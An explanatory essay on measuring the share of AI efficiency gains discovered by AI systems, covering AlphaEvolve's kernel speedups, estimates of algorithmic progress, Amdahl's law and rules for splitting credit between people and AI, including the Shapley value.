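# Measuring what share of AI efficiency gains are discovered by AI systems

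## What the share is, and which similar numbers it is confused with

AI's share of efficiency gains is the fraction of those gains that AI systems, rather than people, discovered. An efficiency gain here is a reduction in the computation, time or money needed to get the same result when building or running AI models. Developers have always looked for such gains, and in the last few years they have begun to give some of that search to AI systems. Measuring the share requires estimating the size of every gain and then agreeing on who gets credit for it.

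Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system of the same name that rewrites code, tests the new versions and builds on the best of them. The system was used to improve a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on an AI chip. A model runs the same few kernels over and over. This one multiplies large grids of numbers (matrices), and AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster by finding a better way to split a large multiplication into smaller pieces. Google's engineers put the new code to use, and the time it takes to train Gemini, Google's main family of models, fell by 1%. Together the two figures imply that this kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time.

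AlphaEvolve found the 1% in the sense that no person wrote the winning code, but the system cannot start by itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to a different problem (computing on encrypted data), describes what a programmer has to supply first: instructions for the task, an initial piece of code to improve, and an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. Somebody at Google presumably also decided that this kernel was worth optimizing.

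The human part can matter a lot. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to a kernel-writing contest in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*. People set the goal, built the tests, picked the reference code, stepped in when progress stalled and approved the final versions, while AI systems wrote the candidate kernels. The team also had AI systems search on their own on the same five problems. Those kernels ran 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than the ones made with human help, and two of the five were slower than the contest's baseline code. One could give the AI systems all the credit for the better kernels because they wrote them, or only part of it because they did so much worse alone. These two answers rest on the same measurements but use different credit rules, the stated rules for dividing an improvement between people and AI.

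### Where efficiency gains arise

A modern AI model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is any use of the finished model, such as answering a question. An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Training and inference are both expensive for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day, and both can be made cheaper.

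Some of those savings are algorithmic gains, which come from better model designs, training methods or data that reduce the computation needed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives as one example the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Another is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much computation to train, though the larger model had to be trained first. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of this progress, so it considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

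Infrastructure gains come from better use of given hardware. The model needs the same arithmetic as before, but the chips finish it faster or stand idle less. Some gains come from faster kernels, and others from compilers, the programs that translate code written by people into chip instructions and rearrange them to run quickly. Google DeepMind notes that engineers rarely edit these low-level instructions by hand because compilers have usually optimised them heavily already, yet AlphaEvolve sped up one widely used kernel by up to 32.5% by working at that level. Savings can also come from the software that serves a model to its users, or from scheduling, which decides which job runs on which machine. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

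The difference matters for measurement because a count of arithmetic operations would miss the Gemini saving entirely. It also affects what gains to expect in future. According to the online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the work of optimising for a particular set-up of hardware and model is never finished, because the set-up keeps changing, but the gains always have a limit. AI systems probably do best where they get a quick and reliable score. A computer can time a kernel in moments, while testing a new training method may take a large and expensive run. AI's share could therefore be high among infrastructure gains and low among algorithmic ones in the same company and the same year, which is a good reason to report the two separately as well as together.

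### The share as a fraction

Suppose a developer adopts a number of changes in a year. The first cuts the cost of getting the same result by a factor f₁ (so f₁ = 2 means half the cost), the second by a factor f₂, and so on. The credit rule assigns AI a part of each change, c₁, c₂ and so on, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then:

AI's share of gains = (c₁ log f₁ + c₂ log f₂ + …) ÷ (log f₁ + log f₂ + …)

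The share uses logarithms because efficiency factors multiply. Two changes that each halve the resources needed together cut them to a quarter, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum to which each change contributes equally. The denominator is the total gain over the period, including what people found without AI help. A saving counts once, in the period when the developer adopts it, even if it keeps saving resources for years, as Google's scheduling rule does.

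A share means very little unless it is stated with its period, its credit rule and the gains it covers. The denominator is easy to forget, and it can be large. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. In natural logarithms, the Gemini kernel's 1% saving is about 0.01 and a tenfold gain is about 2.3. Even if AlphaEvolve gets all the credit, the kernel would make up roughly 0.4% of a year's progress, or 1.5% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. About 230 such discoveries would add up to a tenfold gain. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI's figure describes the whole field and leaves out infrastructure gains. But it shows that AI systems can make real and impressive discoveries and still account for a small share of the gains.

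### Four numbers that people quote in its place

Suppose a laboratory adopts two changes in a year. Its researchers think of a better way to select training data, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.6. AI agents write most of the code for this change and run the trials. Separately, an agent searching for slow kernels proposes rewrites that cut costs by a further factor of 1.25. Together, the changes halve the laboratory's costs, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. The laboratory uses a crude rule that gives all the credit for a change to whoever proposed it.

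| Quantity | Facts in the invented example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of gains | log 1.25 ÷ log 2 | 32% |
| Share of code written by AI | Agents wrote 9,000 of 10,000 new lines | 90% |
| Share of research tasks led by AI | Agents led 60 of 100 tasks | 60% |
| Productivity of researchers | Each finishes three times as many experiments as without AI | 3× |
| Acceleration of progress | Costs halved in one year; the previous halving took two | 2× |

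All five values can be true at once, so a press release could truthfully lead with any of them. The first is the most sensitive to definitions. If the laboratory gave agents half the credit for the data method because they did the trials, AI's share would rise from 32% to 66%, and nothing else in the table would change.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these numbers to collect and the least relevant to the share of efficiency gains discovered by AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it adopted as of May 2026 to Claude, the family of models it develops. But a ten-line change may halve the cost of training, while thousands of lines may go into clean-up or exploratory tools that don't make any model cheaper.

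Counting the research tasks that AI does comes closer to measuring its share of discoveries, because it includes experiments and analysis as well as writing code. But it gives every task the same weight and doesn't separate having an idea from carrying it out. One Anthropic employee described the current division of labour as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them", only much faster than before. In a laboratory like that, agents could lead most of the tasks and still get almost no credit if it goes to whoever proposed the idea, though they would get most of it if it goes to whoever carried the idea out.

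Productivity compares what a researcher produces with AI to what the same researcher would produce without it, so it is a multiple, not a share. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was about four times as much output, which the company thought was somewhat too high. Faster work by each person also does not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because experiments may have to wait for chips and code may have to wait for a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but says that overall progress will likely not speed up as much.

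Acceleration, the present pace of progress divided by the pace in some earlier period, is probably the most tempting substitute for the share, because it seems to measure what people are worried about. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as putting Anthropic's progress at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, which is a share of the *extra* pace and not of all the gains.

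Acceleration and the share can even move in opposite directions. If a company replaced all its kernel engineers with equally good agents, AI's share would rise but the pace would not change. If AI only helped people test their own ideas three times as fast, the pace might rise a good deal while the share, under the proposer rule, stayed at zero. More chips or staff could also raise the pace without any AI involvement.

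### Why people want the number, and who has published it

Interest in this share comes from an old idea that AI could speed up its own improvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would bring on an "intelligence explosion". The term recursive self-improvement now usually means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, which Anthropic says has not happened yet. Efficiency gains are a less dramatic route to the same feedback. If inference gets cheaper, the same chips can run more agents. Those agents can try more experiments, and some of the experiments make inference cheaper again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much each round improves efficiency. Karthik Tadepalli modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published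 by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. A self-sustaining acceleration with fixed chips and fixed human labour appeared in 49% of the simulations, and the largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. But that rate alone can't show whether the feedback is happening. The share is meant to distinguish a tenfold yearly gain that came entirely from human ideas, which would involve no feedback, from a smaller gain that came mostly from AI.

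No AI company appears to have published AI's share of efficiency gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has headings for agent usage, researchers' time, lines of code, experiments and a capability index (a single score combining a model's results on many tests), but none for this share. Anthropic gives figures for code, staff opinion and performance on set tasks. Google DeepMind comes closest in one respect, because it reports the size of particular savings that its system found, but these are only some of the AI-found savings, and it gives no total for gains from all sources to divide them by.

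Most proposals for better reporting also leave out the share. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend fourteen metrics to companies and governments, but none is AI's share of gains. The closest is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They list "attribution difficulties" among this metric's limitations. It cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or larger training runs, let alone an agent's idea from a researcher's.

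Some of the missing data may already exist inside AI companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. Those results would provide much of the data needed for the share's denominator. For the numerator, the companies would also need a register that lists each improvement they adopt, its size, and who or what came up with it.

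## How efficiency gains are sized and added up

A developer with a register of improvements could calculate the total efficiency gain, which is the share's denominator, by measuring each change it adopts and adding up the results. Outsiders have no register, so they estimate the total from trends, comparing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in one year with the computation needed several years later. Researchers have tried both approaches on the period from 2012 to 2023, and the totals differ enough to change any share calculated from them.

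### Compute-equivalent gains and their logarithms

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have had to grow to give the same improvement. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, explains this as a ratio. If the old method needs three times as much computation as the new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 3. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. They mostly measure performance by the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

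Efficiency gains multiply, so savings in dollars or FLOP are a bad way to compare them. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, an early language model. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project can now train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), tuning to the hardware and set-up (2.5×) and better data (8×).

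The dollar savings from better data depend on the order in which the improvements are counted. Better data saves $37,600 if it comes first, cutting the cost from $43,000 to about $5,400, but only $511 if it comes last, cutting the cost from $584 to $73. In both cases the cost falls by a factor of 8, which has a natural logarithm of 2.08. Excluding cheaper hardware, which isn't an efficiency gain, the total gain is 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 100, with a logarithm of 4.61. Data therefore accounts for 45% of the log gain, learning algorithms for 35% and tuning for 20%.

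All this assumes that a factor of 8 stays a factor of 8 whatever else has changed. Often it doesn't.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known total comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the amount of its training text D:

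L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that N and D count for more each year, as if models and datasets were growing at a steady percentage rate. The rates that best fit the data imply that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. The computation developers actually used grew about a million-fold in the same years. Later papers usually give the 22,000-fold figure for 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.

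*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't explain and that economists attribute to technology. The residual also includes anything else the equation fails to capture. If the fit underestimates how much extra training data helps, for example, the missing improvement is attributed to the passage of time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) compared the fit with experiments that held the algorithms fixed and concluded, as a first pass, that the estimated rate of progress might be about nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce an estimated gain of 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year.

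Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data. They also acknowledge that their method can't give reliable figures for short periods or for most single innovations, and a yearly AI share needs both. They did estimate the gain from one innovation, the transformer, at about 7-fold, but with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. A 7-fold gain is log 7 ÷ log 20,000, or 20% of the total. AI's share can be calculated the same way, using the gain from AI systems' discoveries instead of the transformer's.

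### Looking for the 22,000 by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the total efficiency gain by measuring individual improvements. They began with ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million weights, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps values inside the network in a workable range, gave a gain of 1.87×. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, a newer activation function (the formula that sets a unit's output) gave 1.17×, and changes to the schedule for the size of training steps gave less than 1.05×. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers,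 came to 7.9×.

A survey of the literature added another factor of less than ten. Gundlach and colleagues put mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, at about 2×, better datasets at up to 3×, and better ways of splitting text into pieces at about 1.6×. This brought the total to about 76×, leaving a gap of about 290×.

They closed most of that gap by changing the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and plotted the loss of each design against the computation it used. The transformer's curve was steeper. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply that this ratio grows about 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold.

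Extending the curves to the computation of a notable 2023 model gives an efficiency gain of 352× from the switch to transformers. The "Chinchilla" rule, which in 2022 corrected how developers divide computation between model size and training data, contributes 3.7×, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

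This is a good explanation of where the 22,000 could have come from, but a weak measurement of the total. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters, so the total relies on an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper estimated 6,930×.

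### Gains that have no single size

The efficiency gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer can depend on how much computation is used, so Gundlach and colleagues express such gains as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method needs C/f(C) of computation to match the performance that the old method reaches with C. A constant f would mean that the gain is the same at every scale, but in this comparison f rose with C, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

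When an innovation's efficiency gain grows with scale, measured progress can continue without any new discovery. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only builds larger ones. An analyst fitting trends would still record algorithmic progress every year, because larger models gain more efficiency from the switch to transformers. In a calculation of AI's share, that growth would add to this year's total gains, the denominator, even though people made the discovery long ago.

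One could instead measure gains at a fixed scale. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× along the actual path of computation with 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. In logarithms, the second gain is about half the first. If the gains that AI systems find don't depend on scale, AI's share would be about twice as large at fixed computation.

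The size of a measured gain depends just as much on which older method is used for comparison. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series has a constant 2× advantage, with no annual growth, when compared with ordinary transformers. The 2× figure is itself doubtful, because Forethought cites other studies that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

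Some gains shrink as models grow, so tests on small models, which researchers use because large ones cost too much, can overstate the gain at larger scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports experiments in which the advantage of Muon, a recent optimiser, over the standard AdamW fell from about 1.4× at 100 million weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion, a loss of nearly three-quarters of the log gain. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared the two optimisers after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. Muon did better when the original training data were limited, but AdamW overtook it with enough data. A register could therefore record the same discovery as a gain or a loss, depending on how much data the test used.

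The size of a gain also depends on the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed to recognise images halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, but every 0.67 months for 88%. A size recorded in a register is therefore of little use without the scale, performance target and older method used in the comparison.

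### How much of it is better data

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older, even though the two designs don't look that different. Epoch AI thinks scale explains part of this discrepancy.

Epoch AI draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) for its view that most of the progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web text. Now they filter it heavily and add synthetic text, which other models generate, aimed at the tasks the developers care about. They also buy data from suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some of the apparent gain is an accounting effect, since analysts usually count the computation for the new model but not for the larger model that produced its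 training text. Epoch AI isn't fully convinced by its own explanation, because some researchers tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more again.

An experiment from September 2026 supports the data explanation, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer datasets gave a gain of 12× and newer designs 3.7×, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a log scale. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think the main value of work on model design was that it made very large training runs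 possible, and a compute-equivalent gain measured at small scale won't capture that.

A register that covered only model designs and training code would miss much of this. It might also miss a lot of what AI systems contribute. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements look like the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error.

### The present range of yearly estimates

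Estimates of algorithmic gains still disagree, even with more studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2- to 6-fold gain per year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many tests into a capability index and estimated a gain of about 6-fold per year with their main method. Their two other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold, according to Epoch AI's summary. The researchers assumed that gains don't depend on scale because they lacked the data to test this.

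GovAI's model of an intelligence explosion requires a single rate of efficiency gain, so it combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold. Half the weight goes to an estimate that the computation needed to *run* a model at a fixed score on science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. The lowest estimate, 0.09 log points, includes only gains that don't depend on scale.

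If an AI system's discoveries in one year together improve efficiency by a factor of 1.25, the log gain is 0.22. The table shows this log gain as a share of several of these totals.

| Source of the yearly total | Yearly factor | Log gain | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.09 | over 100% |
| GovAI, pooled | 2.5× | 0.92 | 24% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 0.99 | 23% |
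| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 1.79 | 12% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.30 | 10% |
| *The Closing Window*, top of the range | 60× | 4.09 | 5% |

The true share cannot exceed 100%, but a calculated share can if the numerator includes gains that the denominator leaves out, or if one developer had a better year than the historical average. A field-wide rate may also not fit any particular company. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimated that the algorithmic progress developers shared was 7.5-fold over its study period, but found differences of up to 61-fold between developers in the computation they needed for the same capability.

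### Speeding up one part of a run

Infrastructure gains are easier to size because a developer can time a job before and after a change. The common mistake is to record the speedup of the improved part instead of the speedup of the whole job.

Let the original job take one unit of time, and let one part of it take a fraction f. The rest takes 1 − f. If that part now runs s times as fast, it takes f/s, and nothing else changes. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

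1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If a part that takes 10% of the time becomes twice as fast, the job takes 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of its original time, so it runs 1/0.95 times as fast, or about 5% faster. Even if the part took no time at all, the job would speed up by only 11%. A register that listed the doubling itself would show a log gain of 0.69 instead of 0.05, more than thirteen times the correct figure. AlphaEvolve's much faster kernel took only 1% off Gemini's training time for the same reason.

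The formula assumes the parts run one after another. If the chips do the slow part while waiting for something else, speeding it up may save no time, so timing the full job is safer than using the formula.

Time is also a better common measure than FLOP for adding infrastructure gains to algorithmic ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main steps, saves time without reducing the number of operations. The time a job takes is the number of operations, which algorithmic gains reduce, divided by the number the chips complete per second, which infrastructure gains raise. The two kinds of gain therefore multiply, so their logarithms add.

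The size of a gain can still depend on the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company whose chips do useful work at 60% of their maximum rate. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the rate drops to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. A register would show a gain of 1.5×, while a comparison of one year with the next would show none. Both are defensible, but if an AI system made the fix, its 1.5× shouldn't be counted as a share of a total taken from the yearly comparison.

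A developer can also reduce the computation needed for inference by using more in training. GovAI cites an estimate that cutting computation per use by a factor of ten requires ten to a hundred times more computation in training. Counting only the reduction in inference overstates the efficiency gain, because part of that reduction came from the extra training.

### Order, interactions and the unexplained remainder

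Logarithms remove the effect of order only when each change multiplies speed by a fixed factor, and Amdahl's law shows that this factor often depends on what else has changed. For example, a job might have two parts that each take half an hour. An AI system doubles the speed of one part, and an engineer doubles the speed of the other. Whichever change comes first cuts the job from 60 minutes to 45, a factor of 1.33, and the second cuts it from 45 to 30, a factor of 1.5. AI's share of the logarithmic gain is therefore 42% if its change came first and 58% if it came second, even though either change alone would save the same amount of time. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, but averaging is a choice about how to assign credit rather than a measurement.

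Changes can also interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from four modern components of the transformer and got 3.55×, but when they replaced all four at once, the gain was only 1.33×. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Measuring a component's contribution by removing it alone therefore overstates that contribution.

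If an AI system had discovered one of the four changes, the activation function with a gain of 1.17×, its share would be 12% of the sum of the separate log gains, but 55% of the log gain that all four achieved together. Calculated the second way, the four shares would add up to far more than 100%. The joint gain is also uncertain, since a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7× instead of 1.33×. To reconcile the two totals, Gundlach and colleagues shrink all the separate log gains in proportion until their sum matches the joint log gain. The shares then add up to 100%, but this method assumes that every change loses the same proportion of its log gain when combined with the others.

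Patel and Han found the same problem with data and model design. Their separate gains of 12× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but the newest design on the newest data gained only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. They still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a design effect explains 88% of the variation in their test scores. Evidently, effects that add in test scores don't necessarily add when measured as log gains in computation.

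The untraced gain, a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000, makes up 19% of the log gain. A company today might have an untraced share of the same size and be able to credit AI with 30% of its traced gains. AI's share of the total would then be 24% if people found all the untraced gains and 43% if AI did. Leaving out the untraced gains would give 30%, which assumes that AI found the same proportion of them as of the traced gains.

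There is no strong reason to think so. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their own remainder could come from data selection, better ways of splitting text, a long tail of small innovations or error in the extrapolation. A company is least likely to measure small changes separately, and agents could produce many of them by running large numbers of trials that each use little compute. Crediting people with the whole remainder might therefore understate AI's share, so a company that can't trace its remainder should publish the 24% and the 43% together.

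## How credit for an improvement can be split between people and AI

Suppose a company gives three groups a month each to make a training run more efficient: engineers without AI, AI agents without engineers, and a mixed team. The engineers make the run 1.2 times as efficient, the agents 1.1 times, and the mixed team 1.6 times. The company adopts the mixed team's version. AI's share of that gain is 20%, 41% or 61%, depending on the rule used to assign credit. The simplest rule can only give AI 0% or 100%.

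The rules give different splits because the engineers and the agents achieved more together than the sum of their separate gains. Measured in log gains, the engineers alone reached 0.18 and the agents alone 0.10, for a sum of 0.28, while the mixed team reached 0.47. Neither side could have produced the remaining 0.19 by itself, and no measurement can determine who should get credit for it.

A company will rarely have all three numbers for a real improvement. Chan and colleagues propose collecting them on test tasks, by comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research problems. They rate this as moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive. They also warn that the gaps between the groups will depend on the people's expertise and the choice of tasks. Long, vague problems tend to favour mixed teams, while well-defined problems that can be worked on in parallel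 tend to favour AI alone.

### Credit to whoever proposed the change

The easiest rule gives the whole improvement to whoever proposed it:

c = 1 if an AI system proposed the change, and c = 0 if a person did

Giving all the credit to whoever had the idea takes one fact per change, which someone can write down on the day, and the shares always add up to 100%. But this method ignores all the work that follows the idea, even when the idea itself took little effort. An agent can list a hundred possible changes in a few minutes, and it gets all the credit even if a researcher with good judgement picks the one that works. An engineer who types "try splitting the matrices differently" also gets all the credit, even if an agent then spends a week working out how.

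A stricter definition of proposing would help. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) examines AI's role in recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication. It counts a research question as AI-originated only if the system had no more than broad guidance about the field and explained why the question was new and significant before anyone selected it. Rewording a person's problem doesn't count. A company could apply a similar standard to efficiency gains by requiring that the agent singled out the change, and gave a reason to expect it to work, before a person chose it.

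Credit can mean recognition for an improvement or a causal contribution to it, and only causal contribution belongs in AI's share of gains. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems. That is a reasonable rule for authorship, because somebody has to answer for mistakes, but using it for measurement would fix AI's share at 0%, even in a laboratory with no human researchers. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on human-AI collaboration, separates recognition from causation in much the same way. A record of who did what can show where AI influenced the work, but it can't determine whether a professional deserves less credit or who is to blame for harm.

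### Credit by stage

A company can also divide each improvement into stages, such as choosing the problem, having the idea, writing the code, testing it and deciding to adopt it. Each stage gets a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and AI gets a part a of each stage, between 0 and 1:

c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an arrangement in which the researcher brings an idea and a rough plan, and the agent writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the results and keeps a report up to date. The researcher checks in occasionally to correct its course. Suppose a researcher thought of a new optimiser, and agents did all the coding and testing but nothing else. AI's share of the gain would be 40% if all five parts of the work were weighted equally, 25% if the idea got half the weight and the other four parts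 split the rest equally, and 70% if coding and testing got 35% each.

The list of stages is as arbitrary as the weights. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them and analysing the results. In the optimiser project, agents could have done all of these except choosing ideas, so equal weights would give them 75% of the credit.

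Still, the rule has the advantage of showing where in the process AI does the work. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a small open language model with help from agents. Nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of task, from level 1 (AI helps with single steps) to level 5 (AI also chooses the research goals). Running experiments and deploying the model came out at level 4. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm came out at level 2, and nobody rated either above 3. These are nine people's opinions of their own project. But if ratings at other laboratories are similar, AI's share by this rule will depend mostly on how much weight design gets. A company that published its ratings by stage would let readers apply their own weights.

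Tian and Narayanan would stop at the description. They argue that a percentage split between people and machines has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures, because time spent, amount of text, originality and importance can give very different answers. They also point out that if AI supplied the key step in an argument and people verified it, the step is still AI's. This matters for a company that gives weight to the decision to adopt a change. If its rules require a person to sign off on every change, equal weights over five stages would cap AI's share at 80%, even if people did nothing but sign.

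### But-for credit

Instead of choosing weights, one can ask how much of the gain would disappear if one side had not taken part. This is but-for credit, and for the mixed team it gives:

AI's but-for credit = (log 1.6 − log 1.2) ÷ log 1.6 = 61%

People's but-for credit = (log 1.6 − log 1.1) ÷ log 1.6 = 80%

The agents' 61% and the engineers' 80% are both correct. They add up to 141% because each figure includes all of the gain that required both the agents and the engineers. The company that sold the agents could advertise the 61%, and the engineers could quote the 80% when negotiating their pay.

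But-for credit is the right number for some decisions. A company deciding whether to keep paying for the agents should care about what it would lose without them, not whether the credits add up. But-for credits work poorly as shares, though, because they can total more or less than 100%. The online essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Without either man, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each gets a but-for credit of zero.

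*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) reports the same result for a 2014 contest between programs that solve hard logic puzzles. Two versions of a program named Riss each solved 172 of the 300 puzzles in one category. Each had a but-for contribution of zero, because the other entrants, including the other version of Riss, could solve every puzzle it solved.

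The but-for share would have a serious flaw as a warning sign, because it could stay at zero even if agents made every discovery in a year. This would happen if agents were exactly as good as a company's engineers at finding efficiency gains, and using both found no more than using either alone. The share would start to rise only once agents found gains that people could not.

The opposite rule credits each side with what it can do alone. AI gets log 1.1 ÷ log 1.6, or 20%, people get 39%, and the remaining 41% is credited to neither. This avoids the calculus problem but gives no credit for working well together, which may be most of what AI contributes now.

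It is also hard to say what a company would do without AI. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI because having AI changes what work a company does. Engineers without agents would probably pick other projects instead of attempting the same ones by hand, and some of those other projects would have produced gains too. Comparing a team of people and AI with engineers doing the same task alone therefore exaggerates what the company would lose without AI.

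### The Shapley value

Crediting each side for what it does alone assumes that it arrived first, while but-for credit assumes that it arrived last. The Shapley value averages each side's added contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who invented it, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967).

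With two sides there are only two orders. If the agents come first, they add log 1.1 = 0.095. If they come second, they raise the engineers' 1.2 to 1.6 and add log 1.6 − log 1.2 = 0.288. The average is 0.191, so:

AI's Shapley credit = ½ × (0.095 + 0.288) ÷ 0.470 = 41%

| Credit rule | AI | People | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side does alone | 20% | 39% | 59% |
| Shapley value | 41% | 59% | 100% |
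| But-for | 61% | 80% | 141% |

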